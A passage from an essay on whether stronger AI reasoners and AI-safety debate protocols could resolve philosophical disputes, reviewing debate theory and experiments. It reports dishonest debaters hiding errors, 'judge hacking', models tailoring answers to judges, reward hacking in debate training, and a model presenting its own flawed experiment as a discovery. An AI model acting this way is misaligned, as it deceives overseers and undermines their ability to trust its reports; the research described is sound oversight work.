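Philosophers can deny this too, by holding that no amount of information about nature settles what is right or what kinds of things exist. One could repair the thesis by adding basic moral principles to F, but then even an ideal reasoner might have no way to know whether those principles were true. Chalmers accepts that in this case we shouldn't expect ideal reasoners to converge on ethics.

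If the thesis is true, people can fail to agree on a question for four reasons: there may be no truth about it, they may agree without noticing because they use words differently, they may not know enough of F, or they may reason badly. Chalmers thinks that many of the hardest questions are of the last kind, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to build better reasoners. But the thesis describes a being with complete knowledge of nature and perfect reasoning, so we can't infer from it how much closer to the answers a merely better reasoner would get. The thesis is also less encouraging about ethics than about the mind, since a person can accept it and still think that there are no moral truths to work out.

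### What each explanation predicts for stronger reasoners

If developers built AI systems that reason much better than any human philosopher, whether those systems would settle the big questions would depend on which explanation is right. Chalmers makes a prediction only for the case of limited intelligence. The other predictions in the table are inferences from the explanations.

| Why philosophers have not converged | What to expect from stronger reasoners | What could spoil the prediction |
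|---|---|---|
| Answered questions leave philosophy | Gains wherever the systems find a decisive method | There may be no such method for the questions that are left |
| There is no truth to find | Little | The systems might at least agree that there is no answer |
| Philosophers talk past one another | Large gains | The disagreement may survive once the words are clear |
| The questions are too far from data | Little | Someone may discover an observation that bears on them |
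| Careers and loyalties get in the way | Large gains | Training may give AI systems loyalties of their own |
| Human minds have a flaw | Gains only if systems trained on human writing do not inherit it | Nobody has identified the flaw |
| Evolution did not select for philosophy | Gains if training does select for it | Developers may be unable to tell good philosophy from bad |
| Humans are not intelligent enough | Large gains | The required level may be far above any system |
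| Humans have the wrong kind of mind | Gains only if the systems think differently enough | They learn their concepts from human writing |

The last row separates McGinn's view from van Inwagen's. The beings who can't conceive of gaps inside objects would have written their books about continuous matter. An AI system that learned from those books might inherit the blind spot. But the books would mention gaps between objects on nearly every page, so the system might instead combine the idea of a gap with the idea of an object's inside, which the beings never did. The outcome would depend on how well AI systems can go beyond the material they learned from.

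More than one of the explanations in the table is probably true, and they could interact. If bias does so much damage in philosophy because no data can correct it, removing the bias would help even without the data.

### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics is the best available place to see what stronger reasoners can do with an old question. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, is part of the eighth problem on Hilbert's list. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

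The best mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, but it would have been a mistake to infer that no reasoner could prove it. The similar inference from the long history of the free-will debate now looks weaker. The proof is also evidence against a crude evolutionary explanation, because neither evolution nor a childhood spent among other people prepared Claude for number theory.

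But the Riemann hypothesis was an open question rather than a disputed one. Mathematicians agreed about what a proof would look like, but nobody had one. Philosophers disagree about free will, and they have plenty of arguments for each answer but no agreed way to tell which are good. An AI system that is very good at finding arguments would supply something philosophers already have.

The way people checked the proof makes the difference clearer. The Lean and Mathlib communities set out four conditions:

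1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. The proof is valid.

Computers could check the last three. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools compared the statements, and several checking programs accepted the proof. Two of those programs come with a formal proof, assuming standard set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the main theorems depended on only three axioms, all standard in Lean.

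Philosophers could put their arguments through the same procedure, but this would settle little. A computer could confirm that the free-will argument in the first section is valid, but hardly anyone doubted that. The axioms would include the claim that a person who could not have chosen otherwise did not choose freely, and compatibilists would reject it as an axiom just as they reject it as a premise. The first condition would also be hard to meet. Experts in number theory had already examined the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis and agreed that it expressed the hypothesis correctly. Compatibilists and their opponents have no formal statement of "people have free will" that both would accept, and writing one would mean taking a side.

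AI success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that greater ability can solve difficult problems, but weak evidence that it can settle disagreements in which both sides already understand the arguments. It gives some support to the prediction that greater intelligence would help where philosophers are missing an idea. In such a case, an AI system might produce a proof like Lewis's result about conditionals, which philosophers could check line by line.

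### Answers without understanding

People now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but most don't yet know why. According to 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), a Chinese news report, Alpöge and Claude also produced a version in ordinary mathematical prose, but considered it too long to publish at more than 250,000 pages. They released a four-page note with the code. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that colleagues would need a long time to digest the proof, and James Maynard said the same of its ideas.

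Two months earlier, in September, both men had signed a protest, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). In it, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because nobody could do it without a new insight. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution until it was fit for a textbook. The medallists fear that a flood of AI results marked true or false will interrupt this process, and that ideas no human takes up will never become part of mathematics.

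The mathematician Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. In a reply published in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Nguyen points out that ideas of what counts as understanding, and even as a proof, have changed before. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, is spread over thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can absorb. Nguyen thinks it may take a community of mathematicians to understand what an AI system has produced, and that this need not be a defect.

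This dispute resembles the one about whether philosophers should want answers or understanding, but philosophers are in a worse position than mathematicians. Mathematicians can trust a proof they don't understand if a computer has checked it. In philosophy, understanding an argument is nearly the only way to check it. If an AI system produced 250,000 pages in favour of free will, readers who couldn't follow them would gain neither understanding nor a good reason to believe the conclusion. Nguyen's village would also be hard to organise, because each philosopher would have to trust colleagues about the parts she hadn't read, which philosophers are reluctant to do.

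### Work that nobody can check by machine

Tests of AI models suggest that great skill at proofs does not bring good judgement with it, because even the best models fall short at research whose quality a person has to assess. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, tests models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong reported in November 2026 that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, even though two of them lead its general index of AI capabilities (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

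*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made in an earlier round of the tests. It ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about those models, when its own experiment had caused them. In general, models in the tests did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at open-ended ones that required judgement.

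This is roughly what we should expect if AI systems improve fastest where someone can check their answers automatically. It isn't direct evidence about philosophy, since planning an experiment and judging a moral theory are different tasks, and a careful philosopher might be a poor experimenter. The weakness also may not last. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch dropped a chart-making task from the tests because one model could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and that Epoch now partly automates that work.

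But Epoch's staff could see when the charts had become good enough, because they have a standard for their own work and can compare a model's output with it. Philosophers have such a standard for clarity and rigour, which AI systems may well come to meet, but not for answers to the big questions. An AI system could therefore answer one of those questions correctly without anyone being able to recognise the improvement.

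Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by humans. This looks like myside bias, although a model could have this preference for another reason, such as that its own style is easier for it to process. If AI philosophers have this bias too, they may defend their first answers as stubbornly as people do. These systems would then not make the predicted gains from escaping human psychology, even if they could prove many theorems.

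## Whether the structure of AI debate removes the obstacle

In an AI debate, a judge decides who wins, so the dispute can end even if neither system gives up its first answer. Stubbornness is therefore less of a problem than it is among philosophers. But the judge still has to decide the last disputed point, and philosophical disputes may end in points that no judge can check.

### How a debate runs

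Irving and colleagues describe the simplest version as a game between two agents, Alice and Bob:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks the winner, for example the agent who said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so each agent learns to maximise its chance of winning.

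"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge deciding where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds better until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent resigns because it doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. An agent that changes its answer loses. If Alice switched to Hawaii, Bob would win, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

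The debate can be short because it follows a single line through the tree of all possible arguments about the question. If both agents are strong, the result on that line is evidence about the whole tree, just as one game between two professionals is evidence about which of them plays better. Developers need these debates only for training. Afterwards they can take the system's answer without a debate, since the system should have learned to give answers it could defend.

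### What the theorem proves

The formal case for debate comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different questions require. Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a computer program, H, that can do only quick checks, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They assume that the agents have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

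| Who argues | When the answer to question *q* is yes | Questions this can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(*q*) = 1 | Those that H can answer quickly (P) |
| One agent | There is a statement *x* such that H(*q*, *x*) = 1 | Those with an answer that H can check quickly once someone supplies it (NP) |
| Two agents, one statement each | There is an *x* such that, for every reply *y*, H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 | A larger class |
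| Two agents, many statements | There is an *x* such that, for every *y*, there is a *z*, and so on, with H = 1 at the end | Those that a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it took (PSPACE) |

Irving and colleagues illustrate the last row by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are really 78,498. Bob asks how many of them are below 500,000. Whatever Alice answers, the figures for the two halves must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong figure, and they divide it in half again. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. If Alice's original figure is correct, Bob cannot win. For the primes below 2^100, a 31-digit number, about a hundred rounds would be enough, although nobody could count those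 primes one by one.

The theorem assumes a judge who is limited but never wrong. It also requires that the judge can decide the last disputed point, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes as debate zooming in on an easily verifiable claim. The assumption of unlimited computing power matters less than it seems. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) uses a different protocol, in which the agent arguing for the correct answer can expect the higher reward even with limited computing power.

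The assumption that matters most for philosophy is that the judge H is a single program. The theorem defines the right answer to a question as whatever follows from H's verdicts at the ends of all the lines of argument. This causes no problem for questions about prime numbers, because any competent judge would give the same verdicts. But two people who would give different verdicts on the last point of an argument are two different programs, and perfect debaters could reach opposite results in front of them.

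Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with people. The mechanism may not explain debate's benefits even in simple cases. In a follow-up to their image-classification experiment, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, the opponent seemed mostly to stop the other agent from exploiting the judge's weaknesses, and not to produce the gains the theory describes.

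### Compared with arguments among philosophers

Philosophers already exchange arguments and counterarguments, so any advantage of AI debate would have to come from its rules or the debaters' abilities.

| | AI debate | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | One person or model, whose decision ends the dispute | Many readers and referees, none of whom can end it |
| Forced verdict | The judge has to pick a winner | Anyone may stay undecided |
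| Reward for winning | The agents' whole reward depends on it | Philosophers can have excellent careers without convincing their opponents |
| Division into small claims | Losing one disputed claim can lose the debate | Someone who loses a premise can repair the theory and carry on |
| Unlimited patience | The agents have it, though the judge does not | Philosophers tire, change subject and retire |

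A judge who must give a verdict ensures that each debate ends, but philosophers could end their disputes in the same way by voting. The rule about small claims is more promising. When Frankfurt's example threatened one premise of a familiar argument about free will, some philosophers dropped the premise and kept the conclusion. An agent that did this in the middle of a debate would lose, so it has a strong reason to begin with the version of its view that it can defend at every step. The judge would then be spared the crude versions, but philosophers might still disagree about the better ones.

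Debate could also help with verbal disputes. Barnes and Christiano (2020) found in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, they introduced a form of cross-examination in which the organisers save a copy of the debater at the moment it makes the statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't tailor its answer. Human philosophers can't be questioned this way, but if Chalmers is right that much of the free-will debate is partly verbal, repeated cross-examination of AI debaters might clear up a good deal of it.

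Rewarding debaters for winning helps only if true answers are easier to defend than false ones. Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, point out that a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it to be false. A debater who believes a false answer might defend it as well as an opponent defends the true one. Philosophers normally believe the positions they defend. Compatibilists and their opponents, for example, are not lying to each other, so even if lies are easy to expose, we can't infer that either side's mistakes are easy to expose.

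Unlimited patience helps the agents, but the judge may be unable to follow their debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which a person can follow only three at a time. In theory this is enough, as it is for a novice judging a game of Go, but they admit that people with this limit may make more mistakes. A reader who checks a philosophical argument three sentences at a time could easily miss a word whose meaning changes between the first page and the last.

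### A moral question followed to the end

Suppose the question is whether hospitals should be allowed to take organs from anyone who dies without having objected. Alice answers yes, because the rule would save lives and wrong nobody. Bob answers no. The dispute could turn on any of these claims:

| Claim | Who makes it | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule would save lives | Alice | Records from places that have adopted it |
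| Most people who leave no instructions would not mind | Alice | Surveys |
| An act can wrong someone who never finds out about it | Bob | Examples, such as secretly reading a friend's diary |
| Using a dead person's body wrongs that person unless they gave permission | Bob | Nothing that both sides accept |

Suppose the records and surveys support Alice, so Bob doesn't contest the first two claims. Alice grants the third, because most judges will find the diary example convincing, but argues that the friend wanted the diary kept private, whereas the dead person never expressed a wish. Bob replies that silence is not enough when it comes to someone's body. The debate now depends on the fourth claim, and no record or survey bears on it. Bob could try to derive it from a more general principle, such as that people still own their bodies after death, but a judge who rejects the claim will probably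 reject the principle too.

Suppose that 60 per cent of judges already rejected this last claim before the debate and 40 per cent accepted it. Alice wins in front of the first group and Bob wins in front of the second. The debate has still been useful, since a judge who opposed the rule only because she thought it would save no lives now has no reason to oppose it. But each judge keeps the view she started with on the premise that decides the matter, so the judges remain split six to four on it even though every debate produces a verdict.

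Training would make the split harder to see. An agent that answers yes beats one that answers no in 60 per cent of debates, so both agents will learn to answer yes. After training, the system will answer yes every time, and people will see only that answer. Someone who didn't know the judges were split might think the question had been settled. If the developers had recruited judges with the opposite split, the system would answer no every time.

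Irving and colleagues suggest that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges may be better than one. For judges drawn from this population, a vote makes the outcome more predictable:

| Number of judges | Chance that Alice wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |

These figures come from the same calculation as Condorcet's theorem, but here we know only that 60 per cent of judges hold a certain view, not whether they are likely to be right.

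Defenders of debate can answer that the example stops too early. Excellent debaters might find a case that changes people's minds about the last claim, or show that the claim has consequences nobody would accept. Philosophers do sometimes change their minds in this way, and we can't rule out that AI systems will be much better at finding such cases. But philosophers have tended to find persuasive cases on both sides, so more skill might not favour either answer. A shift in people's views on a subjective question would also not necessarily show better judgement, which is partly why Carro and colleagues used only questions with known answers in their 2026 experiments.

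A debater might also adapt to the judge. In the 2025 experiments on moral and other subjective questions, Carro and colleagues gave AI models a description of a judge who probably disagreed with them, then let the models choose a side. The models tended to choose the judge's side over the one they had favoured before. A system that did this in training would learn more about its judges than about ethics.

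Other philosophical debates might end in a dispute about how much something counts. Argle and Bargle agreed about the strengths and weaknesses of a theory of holes but weighed them differently. Irving and colleagues recognise that debate follows one line of evidence, while many judgements depend on combining several. They propose that one agent summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they don't know whether it works in general. Addition would require agreed weights, which Argle and Bargle didn't have.

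An honest agent could also answer that nobody can settle the question. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an agent that admits ignorance and successfully argues that ignorance is justified. Alice could point out that the dispute about organs depends on a premise that people disagree about and nobody can test. For some big questions this may be the best answer, and a system that gave it would at least not mislead anyone. But debate would be useless if agents could always win by arguing that nobody can know anything, and philosophers have made strong arguments for this since antiquity. Developers would notice if the agents always pleaded ignorance, but they might not notice if the agents did so too rarely.

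Irving and colleagues left value questions to future experiments. They proposed choosing a subject on which people tend to give biased answers when unaided, then checking whether longer debates reduce the bias. This is a good test where researchers already agree on what an unbiased answer would be, as they might about unfair treatment of job applicants. They have no such agreement on the claim about dead people's bodies.

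### Arguments too tangled to expose

Even when every point has a clear answer, the debaters may be unable to find the one that matters. Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate. The debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50 per cent likely if it is wrong, then argues that the claim supports the answer. By repeating this many times, a debater defending a wrong answer collects enough plausible falsehoods to support almost any conclusion.

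In a simple example, a quick test has shown that a very large number is not prime. The dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Everyone who trusts the test knows that one of these two claims is false, but saying which could require finding the factors, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding the error.

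When people first encounter Zeno's arguments against motion, most are sure that something is wrong but can't say what. Under the original rules of debate, a debater in this position would lose for failing to name the flaw, even if the argument's conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano add that experts are often justified in trusting a judgement that they can't break into steps a layperson could check.

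Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that nobody has to find the mistake:

1. Alice, the prover, divides the main claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each of these is to be true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

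Alice gains more the larger the error in Bob's estimate, but loses if the error is in the opposite direction to the one she claims. Suppose her argument contains ten claims, one of them false, and neither agent can tell which. Bob says that each is 90 per cent likely to be true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If Alice hides the mistake in the same way at the next level of the argument, the error shrinks to about one point, and she gains almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice from gaining much on average, without using much more computing power than she does.

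An honest prover can win too, but only with an argument that is stable enough. If each supporting claim has a chance of at most *ε* of being wrong, stability requires that

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

where a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument. In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Someone would have to discredit a quarter of those favourable studies to overturn the majority, which gives *ρ* = 4 however many studies there are. An argument that needs every one of its premises is much less stable, because *ρ* equals the number of premises. With ten premises and a 5 per cent chance of error in each, the conclusion could fail half the time, which is the limit on valid arguments from the section on why philosophers rarely agree. The figure for the drug would be 20 per cent. The honest prover's guaranteed reward also falls steeply. For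 an argument divided to a depth of three levels, it is 1/256 if *ρ* is 4 and 1/10,000 if *ρ* is 10.

This result is awkward for philosophy, where a typical argument needs all its premises. If the prover can't find a stable version, the protocol counts the argument as unproven even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this caution, arguing that people should be suspicious of conclusions that depend very precisely on many imprecise claims. They are probably right, but the protocol then excludes some good philosophical arguments along with the bad ones. Philosophers could instead build their cases from many separate considerations, though one reply often answers several of these at once.

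Prover-estimator debate does not help resolve the dispute over organs because, like the original version, it treats a person's judgement on the last claim as the truth. If 40 per cent of judges accept the claim that using a body requires permission, Bob's best estimate is 40 per cent. That is the correct probability that a judge will accept the claim, but it does not show whether the claim is true.

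### Judges who make the same mistakes

People also misjudge questions that have a correct answer. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They suggest giving more weight to better judges, training judges, or identifying the questions that people can't judge reliably. Each requires an independent way to tell good judgement from bad, which is easier to find for logic puzzles than for ethics.

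Judges can miss a flaw even after a debater has pointed it out. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 24 debates that an AI judge had got wrong. In the 12 about logic puzzles, the judge's logical errors were almost always to blame, and the losing debater had often identified the opponent's mistake. In six of the other 12, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater persuaded the judge to accept a favourable interpretation. The models were weaker than today's, but philosophers also often miss flaws and dispute what a question means.

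A judge's mistakes are more dangerous when debaters can predict them. Suppose a judge would be right about 950 of the 1,000 points at which a debate could end. A debater that didn't know which 50 the judge gets wrong would seldom benefit from them, but one that did could try to steer every debate towards one of them, and might win nearly every time despite the judge's 95 per cent accuracy. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show that systematic errors of this kind could allow dishonest debaters to win, and call the problem "judge hacking". They suggest that diverse juries could reduce it.

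A majority vote reduces errors if the jurors make different mistakes. Three jurors who each err on 5 per cent of points, independently of one another, would produce a wrong majority on about 0.7 per cent, leaving about seven weak points in 1,000 instead of 50. If all three err on the same points, there are still 50. Voudouris and colleagues therefore predict that shared biases will survive a majority vote. Developers could test jurors on questions with known answers to find ones who make different mistakes, but people whose mistakes differ in arithmetic or history may still share a prejudice about ethics.

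On questions like the one about organs, a jury chosen from many traditions will probably be more divided about the last premise than a jury of friends, and there is no agreed list of errors for its members to cancel out. The developers could make the friends' verdict unanimous by choosing whom to invite. If they used a diverse jury and recorded how it split, they could train the system to report the division and the premise that caused it, instead of presenting the majority's answer as settled.

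## What experiments on AI debate have found

Researchers have mostly tested AI debate on questions whose answers they already know, because otherwise they can't tell whether debate helped the judges. In studies between 2022 and 2024, short debates didn't help people answer reading questions. Debate did help when the debaters could see a passage that the judge couldn't, but results were mixed when the debaters didn't have this advantage. Later studies have looked more closely at what the judges believed beforehand, which matters more for philosophy.

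### People judging unfamiliar facts

In October 2026 Carro and colleagues reported experiments with 507 human judges on ten scientific and technological topics, such as quantum computers, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. Each judge first chose between a true and a false general statement about a topic, for instance that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. About half chose the false one. The judge then chose between two more specific claims. In one pair, the first claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it funded research into them and gave up. After stating how confident they were, most judges read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two claims, in three turns each of up to 100 words. In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single copy defended one claim and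 the judge could question it.

Of the 92 judges who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, 41.3 per cent were right before and 57.6 per cent after. Among the 80 judges in consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which could easily be chance. The table gives the number of judges who changed their answers, calculated from the published percentages.

| | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
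|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

People in consultancy changed their minds more often, but about as often for the worse as for the better. Their average confidence also rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. With debate, people who began with the wrong answer were much more likely to switch than people who began with the right one. The switching rates for these two groups are close to the three in ten and one in ten in the earlier example of philosophers whose arguments lead them towards the truth despite their bias.

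But these judges had little attachment to their answers. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics partly to ensure this. A debater defending the truth could also cite facts that the judge didn't know. Debate corrected many false beliefs, but the judges' final accuracy was not clearly better than chance. Of the 92 judges, 53 ended up with the right answer, and coin tosses would produce at least that many right answers about 9 per cent of the time.

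Combining judges' votes improved accuracy. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debates and 62.5 per cent afterwards. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. The 62.5 per cent figure is close to what Condorcet's theorem predicts, since three independent judges who are each right 57.6 per cent of the time would produce a correct majority about 61 per cent of the time. Discussion did not improve accuracy in a separate experiment, where small groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate and went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent.

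### AI models as judges

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though the fall was not statistically significant. A small open model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5. The models probably knew many of the answers from training, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did.

The researchers also told some models to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic. After reading debates, copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with a true belief rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent accuracy on the specific claims, while copies with a false belief fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent. The same debates moved the two groups slightly further apart, much as the evidence on capital punishment did with people in 1979. This is an imperfect test of bias, because the researchers told the models both to answer from their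 assigned perspective and to revise it if they met strong enough reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro revised its perspective more often, and its accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent.

In panels of three AI judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was right but outnumbered gave up the correct answer during discussion 25.8 per cent of the time. An outnumbered judge who was wrong adopted the correct answer only 17.7 per cent of the time. The judges who were right had been slightly more confident. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5 and 8.6 per cent. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may be more persuasive than right ones among similar judges, though the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that judges gave in to the majority is much stronger. When the rules required a consensus, the judges in three-judge panels agreed more, but their accuracy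 fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent.

In panels that mixed different models and personas, by contrast, outnumbered judges gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones. In panels of seven, they gave up a wrong answer 27.8 per cent of the time and a correct one 11.1 per cent of the time. This supports using varied judges, but nobody has shown that the result carries over to human juries.

### Judges with firm beliefs

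In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people often hold strong views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds and answered the judge's questions.

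Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent over 448 debates, and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent over 448 consultancy sessions. Both groups gained about seven points from debate, but the sceptics also improved with consultancy, and for them the advantage of debate was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The study also found that judges who started out right ended up wrong about half the time when a lone consultant argued for the wrong answer. In debates, where a second AI answered the bad argument, such judges abandoned the correct answer only 12 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on their initial confidence.

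Debate probably also brought the two groups closer together, though Rahman and colleagues measured accuracy, not agreement. If the groups' mistakes were unrelated, a mainstream judge and a sceptic would have agreed on about 53 per cent of claims before debate and 58 per cent afterwards. People who become accurate enough on a true-or-false question must also come to agree, but people can also agree on the wrong answer, so growing agreement alone would not show that accuracy had improved.

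### Training a model to debate

The debaters in the earlier experiments had not been specially trained to win debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on difficult mathematics problems in two roles, Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. A weaker model judged whether Alice's answer was correct, and each role received a higher reward when the judge favoured it. The comparison run did not include Bob.

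Without Bob, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell, which researchers call reward hacking. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without Bob and 77.3 for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

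The researchers had to limit Bob's criticisms to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also admit that a short limit can keep the critic from explaining a complicated point clearly.

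This result is encouraging for mathematics but would be hard to repeat in philosophy. The researchers trained the debaters without using the correct answers, but they needed those answers to measure whether the judge was still reliable. If a critic started winning most debates about free will, its developers couldn't easily tell whether it was exposing bad arguments or just saying things that judges like. The 150-word limit would also be a greater handicap in philosophy, where a good objection often takes more space.

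### Moral questions

In 2025, Carro and colleagues tested debate on questions with no known correct answer. They started with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas but also matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. To find out what four AI models believed, they asked each model every question five times, then asked it again in different words. They dropped a question if any model changed its answer after the rewording, which left 145. The models then debated one another, and another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners. Each model argued for both answers to each question to make the comparison fair.

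The researchers rated persuasiveness with a version of the Elo system, which ranks chess players by their results against one another. All four models were rated more persuasive when they defended their original answers. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which model had written them or what that model believed, it judged the arguments against a model's own view to be clearer and more relevant. The researchers suggest that arguing against a belief may require more elaborate arguments, as lying seems to require of people.

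Carro and colleagues take the higher ratings as evidence for the central claim behind debate, that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. Another plausible explanation is that a model defending its own belief was often defending the judge's belief too, since the debaters and the judge had learned from similar text and may have shared many moral views. When the debaters wrote their arguments at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a question about 85 per cent of the time on average, whichever models were arguing. The judge may have been biased, or one side may usually have had the better case, and there is no answer key to show which.

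Some verdicts clearly depended on something other than the arguments. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing of models. The researchers didn't record the judge's opinions beforehand, and they used no human judges, so the results can't show whether debate changes people's moral views or brings those views closer together.

### Free will before an artificial adjudicator

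Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, staged debates on whether free will exists. OpenAI's o4-mini played every part. In the main experiment, one agent argued as an Empiricist, who relies on observation, and the other as a Supernaturalist, who believes in a non-physical soul. Each agent set out its definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, and gave each of them a strength between 0 and 1. No claim could be stronger than the weakest thing it depended on. The system then calculated the strength of the agent's overall thesis from its *n* claims:

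strength of thesis = average strength of claims × *n* ÷ (*n* + 1)

Three claims with an average strength of 0.6 therefore give a thesis strength of 0.45. For five rounds, the agents challenged each other's positions and replied. An adjudicator scored each exchange, and an agent had to weaken its position whenever the adjudicator upheld an objection to it.

The researchers ran ten debates under each of three standards of judgement, always from the same opening positions. The ethical standard was Kantian, concerned with duty and respect for people's autonomy.

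| What the adjudicator scored | Empiricist won | Supernaturalist won | Exchanges left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 8 | 2 | 8% |
| Logic and ethics equally | 10 | 0 | 12% |
| Ethics | 2 | 9 | 73% |

The last row adds up to eleven wins, presumably because one debate was a tie. In effect, the standard of judgement determined the winner. In one exchange under the mixed standard, the adjudicator accepted that the Empiricist had answered an objection, but ruled against the Empiricist anyway because denying free will threatened human autonomy. This is a poor reason to think that free will exists, as most philosophers on either side would presumably agree.

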